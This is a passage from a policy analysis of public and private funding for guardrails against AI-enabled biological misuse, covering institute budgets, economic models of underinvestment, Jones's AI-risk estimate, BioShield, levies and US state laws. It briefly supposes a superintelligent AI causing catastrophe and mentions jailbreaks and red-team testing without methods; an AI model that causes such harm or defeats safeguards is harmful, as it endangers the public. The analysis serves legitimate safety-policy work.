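The closest US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI, which is part of NIST. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. At least $55 million of that was for AI work, including up to $10 million through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The UK Institute's £66 million for 2025/26 was worth about $88 million at Reid's exchange rate of $1.34 to the pound, almost nine times CAISI's $10 million maximum.

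CAISI's budget has to cover every kind of AI risk it tests for. A laboratory trial large enough to detect moderate uplift would cost almost $8 million, most of the centre's annual budget ceiling. Two trials a year, the pace METR suggests, would exceed that ceiling.

H.R. 9363, a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it after acknowledging that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want a funding dispute to delay the bill.

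Over six years, the bill would authorise a total of $120 million at $20 million a year, or $600 million at $100 million a year. But an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money, so the centre would receive nothing extra until Congress also passed a spending law that included the money.

Almost two months into fiscal year 2027, Congress had still not agreed on spending for the year. A temporary law was keeping the government open until 11 December, and *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reported on 20 November that negotiations were deadlocked. If Congress extends the temporary law, most programmes will continue at 2026 rates and agencies will generally be unable to start new ones, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026). CAISI's funding would then probably stay near its $10 million ceiling, whether or not Obernolte's bill passed.

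A long extension could also delay NIST's new DNA-screening duties, which depend on funding. If budget officials treat them as a new programme, NIST might have to wait for a full spending law or a specific exception.

The State Department has issued a much smaller and narrower funding call, offering $4 million for guardrails on chemical and biological AI models. This is the only public money in the table reserved for guardrails, and it is about twice what the 2025 laboratory trial cost. It could be particularly useful for biological design tools, because many of their developers are university groups without a security team or the income to pay for one.

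### The European Union

In 2025, the European Commission issued a tender worth about €9 million for outside technical help in enforcing the EU's AI Act. One part covers the evaluation of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and others cover subjects such as cyber attacks and loss of control over AI systems, so biology's share is well below €9 million. The Commission can require companies to act on what testers find, while the UK Institute depends on companies' cooperation. The same spending on testing might therefore have more effect in Brussels than in London, provided the Commission uses its powers.

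### Company and philanthropic grants

AI companies also fund outside research. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors committed over $10 million to launch the AI Safety Fund, which is not limited to biology. The Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies founded, said the fund would support independent research, including work on better ways to test models for dangerous capabilities.

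Grants from companies and philanthropies also helped pay for the laboratory trial of novices and for BioTIER. These grants are small compared with the sums the British government has announced, but they have helped fund some of the most useful public evidence in the field.

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have started a "bioresilience" programme whose spending is meant both to prevent misuse of DeepMind's models and to help governments and scientists use AI against outbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. DeepMind reports more than 15 partnerships to help outside groups, but that number is a poor guide to cost, because one partner might receive a few hours of advice and another a year of engineers' time.

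Philanthropic funders can support work that earns no revenue and that governments have overlooked, as Sentinel Bio does with its DNA screening programme. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds both biosecurity and AI safety. It lists individual grants publicly, but one grant to a biosecurity organisation may pay for AI policy, outbreak detection and office rent, so working out how much counts as spending on guardrails takes some guesswork.

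A grant can also appear in more than one organisation's total. If a foundation gave $2 million to an intermediary, which passed it on to a laboratory, adding up the three organisations' announcements would give $6 million, although only $2 million would have been spent.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could change these totals more than any other private funder. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation pledged $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to technical work on AI resilience. It set no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money. If 1% went to guardrails against biological misuse, that would be $250 million, over 60 times the State Department's call. The pledge does not count as spending on guardrails until the Foundation makes grants for them.

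### How the total compares with spending on AI

A rough total should leave out H.R. 9363, which is not yet law, and the OpenAI Foundation's undivided pledge. The other sums in the table come to about $1 billion, with the companies' credits at face value:

| Kind of spending | Approximate total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General biodefence | $490m | 49% |
| Testing and related research, on all AI risks | $515m | 51% |
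| Reserved for guardrails | $4m | 0.4% |

The last row understates public spending on guardrails, because the AI Security Institute and the AI Safety Fund also support some guardrail research with money counted in the middle row. The middle row overstates spending on biology, because most of that money must also cover other risks. About half of the first row is credits, which may cost the companies much less than their face value.

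Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. Much of the $1 billion will last for several years, so the fairer comparison is with one year's share of it. If all of it were spread evenly over four years:

$1bn ÷ 4 = $250m a year

$250m ÷ $725bn ≈ 0.034%

That is about 34 cents for every $1,000 of capital spending. No reasonable change to the exchange rate or the period would close the gap.

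Even so, the ratio is only suggestive, partly because the two figures measure different things. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and other equipment, some of which will run online shops, advertising and ordinary cloud services. The four companies also don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent much of their computing from others. And the cost of a guardrail may not rise with the cost of the data centre. A company that doubles its chips needs more computing for its classifiers, but it can use the same rules on dangerous biology. Whether current spending is enough depends on what the remaining work would cost and how much risk it would remove.

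### What companies do not disclose

AI companies do not publish what they spend on guardrails, so the comparison lacks its most important number. Their spending could easily be larger than the public money. Suppose a company spends a hypothetical $10 billion a year running its models, and its classifiers add about 1% to that, as Anthropic estimates for its own. Those classifiers would cost $100 million a year in computing alone, ten times CAISI's ceiling. Three such companies would together spend more than the $250 million a year calculated above.

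It is also possible that some companies spend very little. Timm and colleagues' results differed greatly between companies with comparable access to money and talent, which suggests that some give guardrails a higher priority than others. But test results don't show how much a company spent, since one company might build a better classifier than another for less money.

Companies would find it hard to produce the figure. The same classifier may block both chemical and biological requests, and the same engineers may work on guardrails one month and on the product the next. Refusal training covers many kinds of harm. A company could count the whole safety team's salaries to look responsible, or only the computing for one classifier to reassure investors about its costs.

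Separate figures would be harder to manipulate than a single total. A company could report how much computing its classifiers use, how many full-time staff build and test them, what it pays outside testers, and what it grants to other organisations. For credits, it could report both the face value and the cost of those that recipients had used. None of these figures would help an attacker get past a guardrail. They would help a government see whether its money was paying for work the companies had neglected or for work they would have done anyway.

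## The case for public money and the case against it

AI companies pay for the guardrails on their own models, so public money helps only if it buys protection the companies would not have bought themselves. Economic theory gives four reasons to expect companies to spend too little, but also reasons to doubt that public research money is the right remedy.

### Why companies may spend too little

An externality is a harm or benefit that an activity brings to people other than those who decide on it. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, nearly all the victims would have no connection to the company that built it. When the company decides how much to spend on guardrails, it has a financial reason to count its own possible losses but not the victims'. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) sees "huge externalities" in what AI companies do and thinks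 the outcome is almost certainly inefficient without intervention.

Courts could correct this by making the company pay for the harm, but a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, so they may take too little care or do something too risky to be worthwhile. Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem, because 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the person would never have borne. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most 10% of the damage from a $10 trillion pandemic, and it might pay nothing if the victims couldn't prove which model the attacker had used.

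Companies also have trouble profiting from safety research. Knowledge is close to a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude people from using it. Richard Nelson argued for public support of basic science on this basis in 1959, and *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) extended the argument to invention in general. Arrow points out that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A company can try to keep a discovery secret, but then others who could use it go without. Arrow expects companies to underinvest most in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research.

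A better way to filter training data fits this description well, because any developer can copy a published method. But companies don't always behave as the theory predicts. Anthropic, for example, published the design of its classifiers, although competitors could learn from it. Nelson himself called his paper and Arrow's "period pieces" in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), and said that economists had learned a lot since. Arrow's ideal of distributing knowledge freely also has an exception here, since nobody should publish working jailbreaks.

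The last reason is that attackers can choose which model to use. If several are equally capable, an attacker will prefer the one with the weakest guardrails, and extra care by the other companies does very little to protect the public. Jack Hirshleifer analysed this weakest-link problem in 1983. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the idea to computer systems and found that overall safety depends on whoever has the least to gain from care relative to its cost. Suppose one company would spend $100 million on guardrails and its rival only $20 million. If attackers can switch freely, the careful company's last $80 million achieves nothing, so it has a reason to cut its spending to $20 million.

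However, companies do not always neglect safeguards when everyone's safety depends on the weakest one. Varian finds that when all the parties have the same costs and benefits, they can reach the best level of effort for the group without outside help, because each knows that its own lapse would waste everyone else's effort. Problems arise when companies differ, and FAR.AI's jailbreak costs suggest that they differ widely, at least outside biology.

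Only one group has to invent a good tamper-resistant guardrail for everyone to be able to use it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people relied on others' contributions most when only the best effort counted and least when only the weakest did. The economic case for public money is therefore stronger for inventing guardrails than for installing them.

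### A model of the shortfall

A simple model shows how much difference these incentives could make. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p₀* if nobody spends anything on guardrails, and that it falls as yearly spending *x* rises:

p(x) = p₀ · e^(−kx)

The number *k* measures how effective the money is. A catastrophe costs society *L*, and the company bears a share *s* of that loss. Society does best when the sum of spending and expected loss, x + p(x)L, is as small as possible. At that point, one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. The company makes the same calculation with *sL* in place of *L*:

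Best for society: x = ln(k·p₀·L) ÷ k

Best for the company: x = ln(s·k·p₀·L) ÷ k

Gap: ln(1/s) ÷ k

Now suppose that *p₀* is 0.1%, *L* is $10 trillion, *s* is 10%, and each $100 million of yearly spending halves the risk. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Then *k* is ln 2 ÷ $100 million, and the results are:

| Choice | Yearly spending | Remaining yearly risk | Expected loss per year | Spending plus expected loss |
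|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | $0 | 0.1% | $10bn | $10bn |
| Best for the company | $279m | 0.014% | $1.44bn | $1.72bn |
| Best for society | $611m | 0.0014% | $0.14bn | $0.76bn |

The company spends $332 million too little. The extra money would prevent about $1.3 billion of expected loss a year, so it would be well worth spending.

The size of the gap does not depend on *p₀* or *L*, as long as the company spends something. If the catastrophe were twice as likely, the company and society would each want to spend $100 million more, and the gap would still be $332 million. This helps because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. But the gap depends heavily on *k*, which nobody has measured.

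| Yearly spending that halves the risk | Best for society | Best for the company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $356m | $190m | $166m |
| $100m | $611m | $279m | $332m |
| $500m | $1,897m | $236m | $1,661m |
| $1bn | $2,793m | $0 | $2,793m |
| $5bn | $2,356m | $0 | $2,356m |
| $10bn | $0 | $0 | $0 |

As halving the risk becomes more expensive, society should at first spend more, because each halving is still worth buying. Above about $6.9 billion per halving, guardrails cost more than they save, and society should spend nothing on them. The company stops spending at a much lower price, about $690 million per halving. Between those two prices, the guardrails are worth having, but the company has no financial reason to provide them.

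Guardrails may also be unable to reduce some of the risk, for example because a state can use its own models. If guardrails could remove at most half the original risk, and each $100 million spent halved only that removable part, the best amounts to spend would fall to $511 million for society and $179 million for the company. The gap would stay at $332 million.

### Jones's estimate for all of AI

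Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied similar reasoning to AI's existential risk, by which he means the risk that everyone dies. His scope is much wider than biological weapons, covering both people who misuse AI, perhaps to make a virus, and a superintelligent AI that causes the disaster itself. His estimate also includes all spending that reduces the risk, whoever pays for it.

Jones starts from the value that US government agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 per person that the US economy produces in a year. He also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He accepts that this may not have been the right amount.

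His main calculation makes these assumptions:

- There is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part.
- The lives of future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of its output a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the calculation also counted future generations the size of today's population, spending would rise to 29.5% of output.

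Because the assumptions are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. In an interview for Stanford's business school, he told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

The results depend most on whether the first dollar is worth spending. In Jones's approximation, it is worth spending if the following product is greater than one:

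effectiveness × years × value of the lives that spending could save

With Jones's main assumptions, including a 1% chance of extinction, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The 0.6 means that people would give up 60% of a year's output to remove the preventable risk. Jones considers 1% a reasonable benchmark and cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But these estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, and if the chance were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

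Jones's figures can't simply be scaled down to guardrails against biological weapons. RAND's threshold of about 70 million deaths is a little under 1% of the world's population. If a 1% chance of an attack that size replaced his 1% chance of extinction, the value of the lives at stake would fall to less than a hundredth of his figure. The product would be about 0.03, and the best spending would again be zero, mainly because he assumes that removing half of the preventable risk takes a whole year's output. Guardrails against a single kind of misuse should be far cheaper, as Anthropic's classifiers are.

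Jones's estimate is therefore better evidence that society spends too little on AI risk as a whole than on biological guardrails in particular. One per cent of US output would be roughly $300 billion a year, over 1,000 times the $250 million or so a year that funders have disclosed spending on this field. It is unclear whether anyone could use that much money well, since METR already finds it harder to get skilled staff than money.

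Jones's argument does not require unusual moral views, since he gives future people no weight in his main figure. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. But their case, like Jones's, is general and does not show that research on guardrails is the best use of the money.

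### Why companies should perhaps pay

Many people think whoever creates a risk should pay to control it, as a factory should pay to clean up a river it pollutes. On this view, it is unfair for taxpayers who may never use a chat model to pay for protecting the public from a product that makes someone else rich. The companies can also afford to pay. The $332 million gap in the example is less than five cents for every $100 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

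Subsidies can also encourage the risky activity itself. Shavell argues that safety regulation can make a company take care but doesn't make it bear the expected losses that remain, so the company may still build things that society would be better off without. A subsidy for guardrails has the same weakness, and it also makes releasing a dangerous model cheaper.

These are good reasons to make companies pay, but governments can't easily charge everyone who creates the risk. A university group that gives away a biological design tool has no sales to tax, and a foreign developer is hard to charge for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Companies can also pay for the work without doing it themselves. Jones asks, for instance, whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. That would make the industry pay without letting it choose the research.

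Another objection is that companies hold most of what researchers need. Outsiders can't see the signals inside Claude that Anthropic's least compute-intensive classifier uses, and the published tests of data filtering used small models. Public money could therefore pay for careful work on models that no longer matter, while companies solve the real problem internally.

That is a serious objection to funding research without access to models, but governments also have something to offer. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense argues that developers need government information about biological threats to build good safeguards, and that federal agencies need access to advanced models to understand what the models can do. Evaluating these risks is the work companies are least suited to do alone, and the commission says the United States has "woefully underinvested" in the capacity to do it.

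Defenders of the companies can also point out that the market already rewards safety. Businesses are unlikely to buy a model that embarrasses them, and an AI company whose model helped cause a mass killing might not survive. Leading companies tightened their guardrails in 2025 without waiting for proof of danger. If they continue to do so, public spending may be unnecessary.

Reputation probably explains much of what the best companies do. But it has the same limit as liability. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so even the threat of ruin would not make a $1 trillion company treat a $10 trillion disaster as a $10 trillion loss. Customers also notice some failures more than others. A biologist sees immediately when a model refuses a harmless question, but can't easily tell how well it would resist an expert attacker. A company may therefore gain more sales by reducing false positives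 than by stopping jailbreaks.

Governments find it hard to spend research money well. Arrow favoured public finance, but he admitted that choosing the right amount to spend was even harder for research than for roads and bridges, and that contracts that reimburse a company's costs lead to abuses. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch of RAND described how aircraft companies promised too much once the military paid for development and they no longer risked their own money.

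### Whether rules would do more

Shavell considers several remedies for companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, including compulsory insurance, but none of them is a research subsidy. If insurers can see how careful a company is, they can charge careless companies more, and the premium makes the company take account of the whole expected loss. If they can't, compulsory insurance may make companies less careful. Shavell imagines a power company with $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant, and then skimps on inspections because its own money is no longer at risk. AI insurers would face this problem until they had reliable tests of guardrails.

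A government could also let only companies with substantial assets build powerful models. Shavell (2005) finds that such a requirement discourages people from taking on risky activities too often. However, his earlier paper explains that it can also exclude those who could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. In AI, it could shut out universities and small companies and leave the field to the largest ones.

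Varian's analysis gives a more specific reason to prefer rules when the weakest party determines everyone's safety. He finds that making parties pay for any harm they cause does not generally produce the right amount of care in that situation. A standard of due care can, because parties then pay for harm only if they fall short of the standard. The standard can also give all the companies a common level to aim for. Public grants to the most careful developers would do little to make the least careful one safer, but a common standard would apply to it directly.

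A standard enforced only through damages can still fail if the company has too little to lose. In the earlier example, suppose that a court expected companies to spend the full $611 million on guardrails:

Cost of meeting the standard: $611m

Cost of ignoring it: $279m on guardrails + $144m in expected damages = about $424m, before rounding

The company would save money by ignoring the standard. In this model, it would comply only if it could pay at least 37% of the damage. A due-care standard is still better than a rule that always makes the company pay, under which it would spend too little unless it could pay for all the damage. This agrees with Shavell's general result that companies start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under a due-care rule. But it would be safer for a regulator to check the guardrails before release and stop the sale of models that did not meet the standard.

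US Vice President J.D. Vance has warned that heavy regulation could crush start-ups and strengthen the large companies that can afford to comply, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS responds that stronger security against biological weapons is justified. It adds that leading companies' safeguards are voluntary and that only a handful of biological design tools have any safeguards.

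Regulators can only require guardrails that exist. They could reasonably require classifiers for hosted chat models, since companies have shown that classifiers work fairly well and cost little to run, and such a rule would probably do more than another research grant. But nobody has yet invented guardrails that can't be removed from an open-weight model, so regulators can only allow or forbid its release. Enforcing rules also takes public money, as it does for the new US policy on DNA screening. CSIS therefore asks Congress to fund NIST and its AI testing centre in proportion to their duties, after the Trump administration proposed cutting their budgets.

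### Whether public money replaces private money

A government grant may lead companies to spend less on guardrails, even if they already spend too little. Suppose that, in the example, the government spent $332 million on guardrails to close the gap. That would reduce the risk below the level the company would have paid to reach, so the company would spend nothing. Total spending would then be $332 million, only $53 million more than the company would have spent alone. To reach $611 million, the government would have to pay for everything or require the company to keep paying its share.

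The best evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from research and development (R&D) in other industries. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses data on industries in the wealthy countries of the OECD and on firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which could make a simple comparison misleading. The study therefore looks at increases in public R&D predicted by changes in defence research, which are less likely to be a response to an industry's commercial prospects.

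Moretti and colleagues found that, on average, a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded R&D. ITIF (2019), a technology-policy think tank, gave a figure of 4.3% from a version of the study published that year, so the size of the effect depends on the analysis, but both estimates are positive. Public R&D in one country also raised private R&D in the same industry in other countries, which matters here because British money often supports work on American companies' models.

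These are percentages, so the effect in dollars depends on how much companies already spend. If a government spent $1 billion on an industry's research and companies spent $2 billion, another $100 million of public money would bring in $100 million to $120 million from companies. If companies spent only $200 million, the same public money would bring in $10 million to $12 million. Making this calculation for guardrails requires knowing how much AI companies spend on them.

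Like defence research, research on guardrails is meant to protect the public and involves uncertain projects, some of them secret, that governments care about more than ordinary customers do. But a defence company that invests its own money can hope to sell the resulting aircraft or missiles to the government. A company that develops a better biological guardrail has no comparable buyer, unless governments start to demand strong guardrails in the AI services they buy. Defence research may also lead to civilian products, while a method for removing knowledge of virology from a model is unlikely to.

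The scale is also different. In an earlier version of the study, van Reenen and colleagues note that defence R&D in many countries far exceeds all other public subsidies for innovation. The United States spent $78 billion on it in 2016, according to ITIF, while the State Department's call for work on guardrails offers $4 million. The study also measured all private R&D in an industry, so if public money for AI safety led companies to do more research on making their models faster, that would count as a success without improving biosecurity.

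The study is good evidence against the general claim that public research money simply replaces private money, but weak evidence about guardrails, where the effect probably depends on what the government buys. Paying for classifiers that a company would have installed anyway is likely to replace private spending. Research that makes guardrails cheaper can have the opposite effect. In the earlier model, if public research lowered the cost of halving the risk from $1 billion to $500 million, the company's best spending would rise from nothing to $236 million. If research lowered that cost from $100 million to $50 million, the company would spend $89 million less, but the remaining risk would still fall by half. A government that wants to know whether its research money worked should therefore measure both how well the guardrails perform and how much companies spend on them.

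## How public money can be spent

Governments can pay for work on guardrails in several ways, which differ in who bears the cost if the work fails. A university keeps a grant even if its idea doesn't work, while a team competing for a prize gets nothing unless it wins.

### Grants, government testers and mission agencies

A research grant pays a university or non-profit group in advance. It suits early work such as tamper-resistant training, where nobody can yet specify the finished product in a contract. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, funds research into making AI systems behave as people intend. Its backers include government bodies, philanthropists and companies such as Microsoft and Anthropic, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Pooling money lets a small funder support research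 without hiring its own scientific reviewers.

Grants often fail because researchers can't get what they need to study the real problem, such as access to large models. A funder should arrange that access before awarding the money. A funding pool that includes AI companies could ask them for access, but would need rules to stop the companies from steering grants away from subjects they find awkward.

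A government laboratory employs permanent staff, who can handle classified information and repeat a test whenever a company changes its model. A larger budget seems to help such a laboratory find weaknesses. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK Institute and none found by the US testing centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The UK Institute has a far larger budget than the US centre and more than three times the staff. But the cards show only what the companies chose to publish, so they may understate the US centre's work.

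A government tester may also lack authority. Transformer points out that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to listen to the US centre.

A mission agency starts with a practical goal, funds several teams to reach it and can drop those that fall behind. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has a programme called FELIX that develops ways to detect engineered organisms. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that Congress pay to turn FELIX into a permanent service. The recommendation reflects a common problem with mission agencies, which can produce a working tool that no other agency has the budget to run. A mission agency for guardrails could have the same red team test rival ways of protecting open-weight models, but someone would have to agree in advance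 to maintain the one that worked best.

### Prizes and bounties

A prize pays whoever meets a published target. Prizes and bug bounties suit problems where success is easy to check and the funder doesn't know who is most likely to succeed.

Anthropic's bounty programme shows that participants can miss serious weaknesses that other experts find. A government could run a similar programme across several companies' models, which would let it set the rewards and decide what to publish.

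Prizes cost the funder nothing if everyone fails, because the competitors pay for their own attempts. Suppose 20 teams each spend $500,000 trying to win a $5 million prize. A team with an average chance of winning can expect to get back $250,000, half of what it spends. Large companies can afford that gamble, but most university groups can't, so a funder may have to give small grants to promising entrants as well.

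An open competition to defeat biological guardrails would also encourage strangers to collect dangerous answers. It would be safer to offer the prize for building a guardrail and to let only vetted testers attack the entries.

### Project BioShield and BARDA

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. The main precedent in biosecurity is Project BioShield, which the US Congress created in 2004, after the anthrax letters, to obtain drugs and vaccines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Drug companies had little reason to develop these products because the diseases were too rare to create much of a commercial market.

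According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, the health department can contract to buy a product up to ten years before delivery, at a fixed price and quantity, so the company knows the minimum it will earn if it succeeds. The department can pay up to half of the contract's value before delivery, as the company reaches agreed milestones. It can sign such contracts only for products against threats that the Department of Homeland Security has judged serious enough to affect national security.

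The programme began badly. In November 2004 the department agreed to pay the company VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. It ended the contract in December 2006 because VaxGen had missed a critical milestone, according to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by Congress's spending watchdog. Most of the payment depended on delivery, which should have limited the financial loss, but the government had waited two years and received no vaccine.

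A promise to buy a vaccine doesn't help a small company pay its bills while it is still running trials. Congress responded to BioShield's early problems by creating the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which manages the purchases and also funds development.

Congress set aside $5.593 billion for BioShield's first ten years, then withdrew or redirected $2.291 billion, about 41%. Roughly $1.8 billion of that went to BARDA for developing countermeasures, so most of it still served a similar purpose, but companies had less reason to believe that the government would have money to buy their products. Since then Congress has funded BioShield year by year, with $255 million for fiscal year 2014 and $825 million for 2025. The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group, asked for $1 billion in its *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025).

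The results after 20 years are fairly good:

| Measure | Result by July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Total BioShield funding | Over $12 billion |
| Products supported | 39 |
| Already approved when BioShield bought them | 3 |
| Approved later by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 22 of the other 36, or 61% |
| Available under a different process | 2 |
| Still in late development | 6 |

These figures come from ASPR's *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024), published by the health department office that includes BARDA. ASPR's undated page *Project Bioshield* gives 29 projects instead of 39 products, but the same 25 approvals. Doctors have used some of the products in outbreaks, including an Ebola vaccine in Africa and a smallpox vaccine against mpox. BARDA has announced its 85th FDA approval or clearance across all its programmes.

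Nobody can say how many of these products would exist without BioShield. Companies would probably have developed some of the more widely useful ones, such as burn treatments, but few would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a botulism antitoxin without a buyer.

According to ASPR's 2024 review, upkeep remains the biggest difficulty because the government has to keep stockpiles adequate and factories available. ASPR (2026) puts the total US need for medical countermeasures at $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. Funding at the levels proposed for 2026 would fall $33.5 billion short, about half of the total. The estimate covers much more than BioShield and does not account for competing demands on the budget.

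A purchase commitment could suit guardrails that have no paying customers, such as security for benchtop DNA synthesisers or a tamper-resistant method for open-weight models. But a guardrail can stop working much sooner than a vaccine expires, because attackers look for ways around it. The government should therefore keep paying only while the guardrail works. In a $20 million contract, for example, it could pay $10 million at milestones and then $2 million a year for five years, provided the guardrail passed a new red-team test each year. If the guardrail failed the third test, the government would have paid $14 million and could spend the other $6 million on a replacement.

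Governments can also make smaller commitments as ordinary customers. Britain's Sovereign AI programme has up to £100 million to buy new AI products that public-sector bodies will use. This approach works better for a product that a public agency could use itself, such as a monitoring tool, than for a guardrail whose main users would be thousands of independent developers.

### Shared facilities, matching funds and levies

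Shared infrastructure, such as the free DNA-screening tools, is useful when many groups need something that none of them could afford alone. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants secure facilities for testing leading, open-weight and specialised biological models before release, with datasets and experts in place before a crisis. A shared facility can save small developers a lot of money, but it may end up with new equipment and no money for staff, so funders should budget for operating costs from the start.

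With matching funds, the government pays part of a project's cost and the recipient provides the rest. Britain does this in a grants programme for AI datasets and automated laboratories. Grants of £1 million to £9 million per project cover up to 100% of eligible costs if the results are openly accessible, but typically up to 50% for commercial projects, according to GrantFinder's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Open to UK Organisations* (2026). Spending could reach £160 million over four years, subject to approval, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*.

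A matching requirement tests whether a company values the work enough to spend its own money. The test is weaker if the company can contribute credits at list price. Suppose that a £6 million project gets £3 million of public cash and £3 million of credits that cost the company 40% of their face value:

Company's real cost: £3m × 0.4 = £1.2m

Government's share of the real cost: £3m ÷ (£3m + £1.2m) ≈ 71%

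The government would think it was paying half when it was paying more. It could avoid this by valuing credits at what they cost the provider, or by requiring part of the match in cash.

A levy raises money from developers instead of taxpayers. Illinois has a small one in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The state can charge large developers fees, divided pro rata, to cover the cost of running the law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. The fees do not pay for research, but a wider levy could.

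Levies are a good way to fund work that benefits the whole industry. However, a regulator that depends on levies from a few large companies may become reluctant to upset them. Fixed fees that go into a general fund would reduce that risk.

### Rules that make companies pay

Rules can make companies pay for guardrails and testing without public grants. These rules differ in how much they require of each company and how much a company loses by not complying.

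| Rule | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | A published plan for managing catastrophic risk and a yearly independent audit, both from 2028 | Low penalties, and the company hires its own auditor |
| California's SB 813 | Nothing from AI companies, which may choose to hire a state-designated auditor | Voluntary |
| California's AB 1405 | Registration for anyone offering AI audits | Creates no demand for audits |
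| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reporting for the most powerful general-purpose models | Companies do much of the testing themselves |
| Liability | Payment for harm, if victims can prove who caused it | The company can lose no more than it owns |
| Compulsory insurance | Cover for harm to others | Insurers need reliable tests to set fair premiums |

The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The risks it covers include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The auditor checks whether the company has complied, and the company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

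This is an advance on voluntary promises, but the audit may reveal little about how strong the guardrails are. As Levi and colleagues describe the law, each company sets its own capability thresholds and guardrails in its plan, so a company could pass by carefully following an unambitious plan. Illinois could make the audit more demanding by requiring the auditor to test the guardrails against a common minimum, such as FAR.AI's.

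Illinois's penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, a company could save money by skipping it, though the bad publicity might cost more. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, 100 times Illinois's maximum for a single violation.

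California's new laws help create the auditors Illinois will need. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating expert auditors. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, creates an auditor registry with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. Auditors will have to register, according to the law-firm briefing *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

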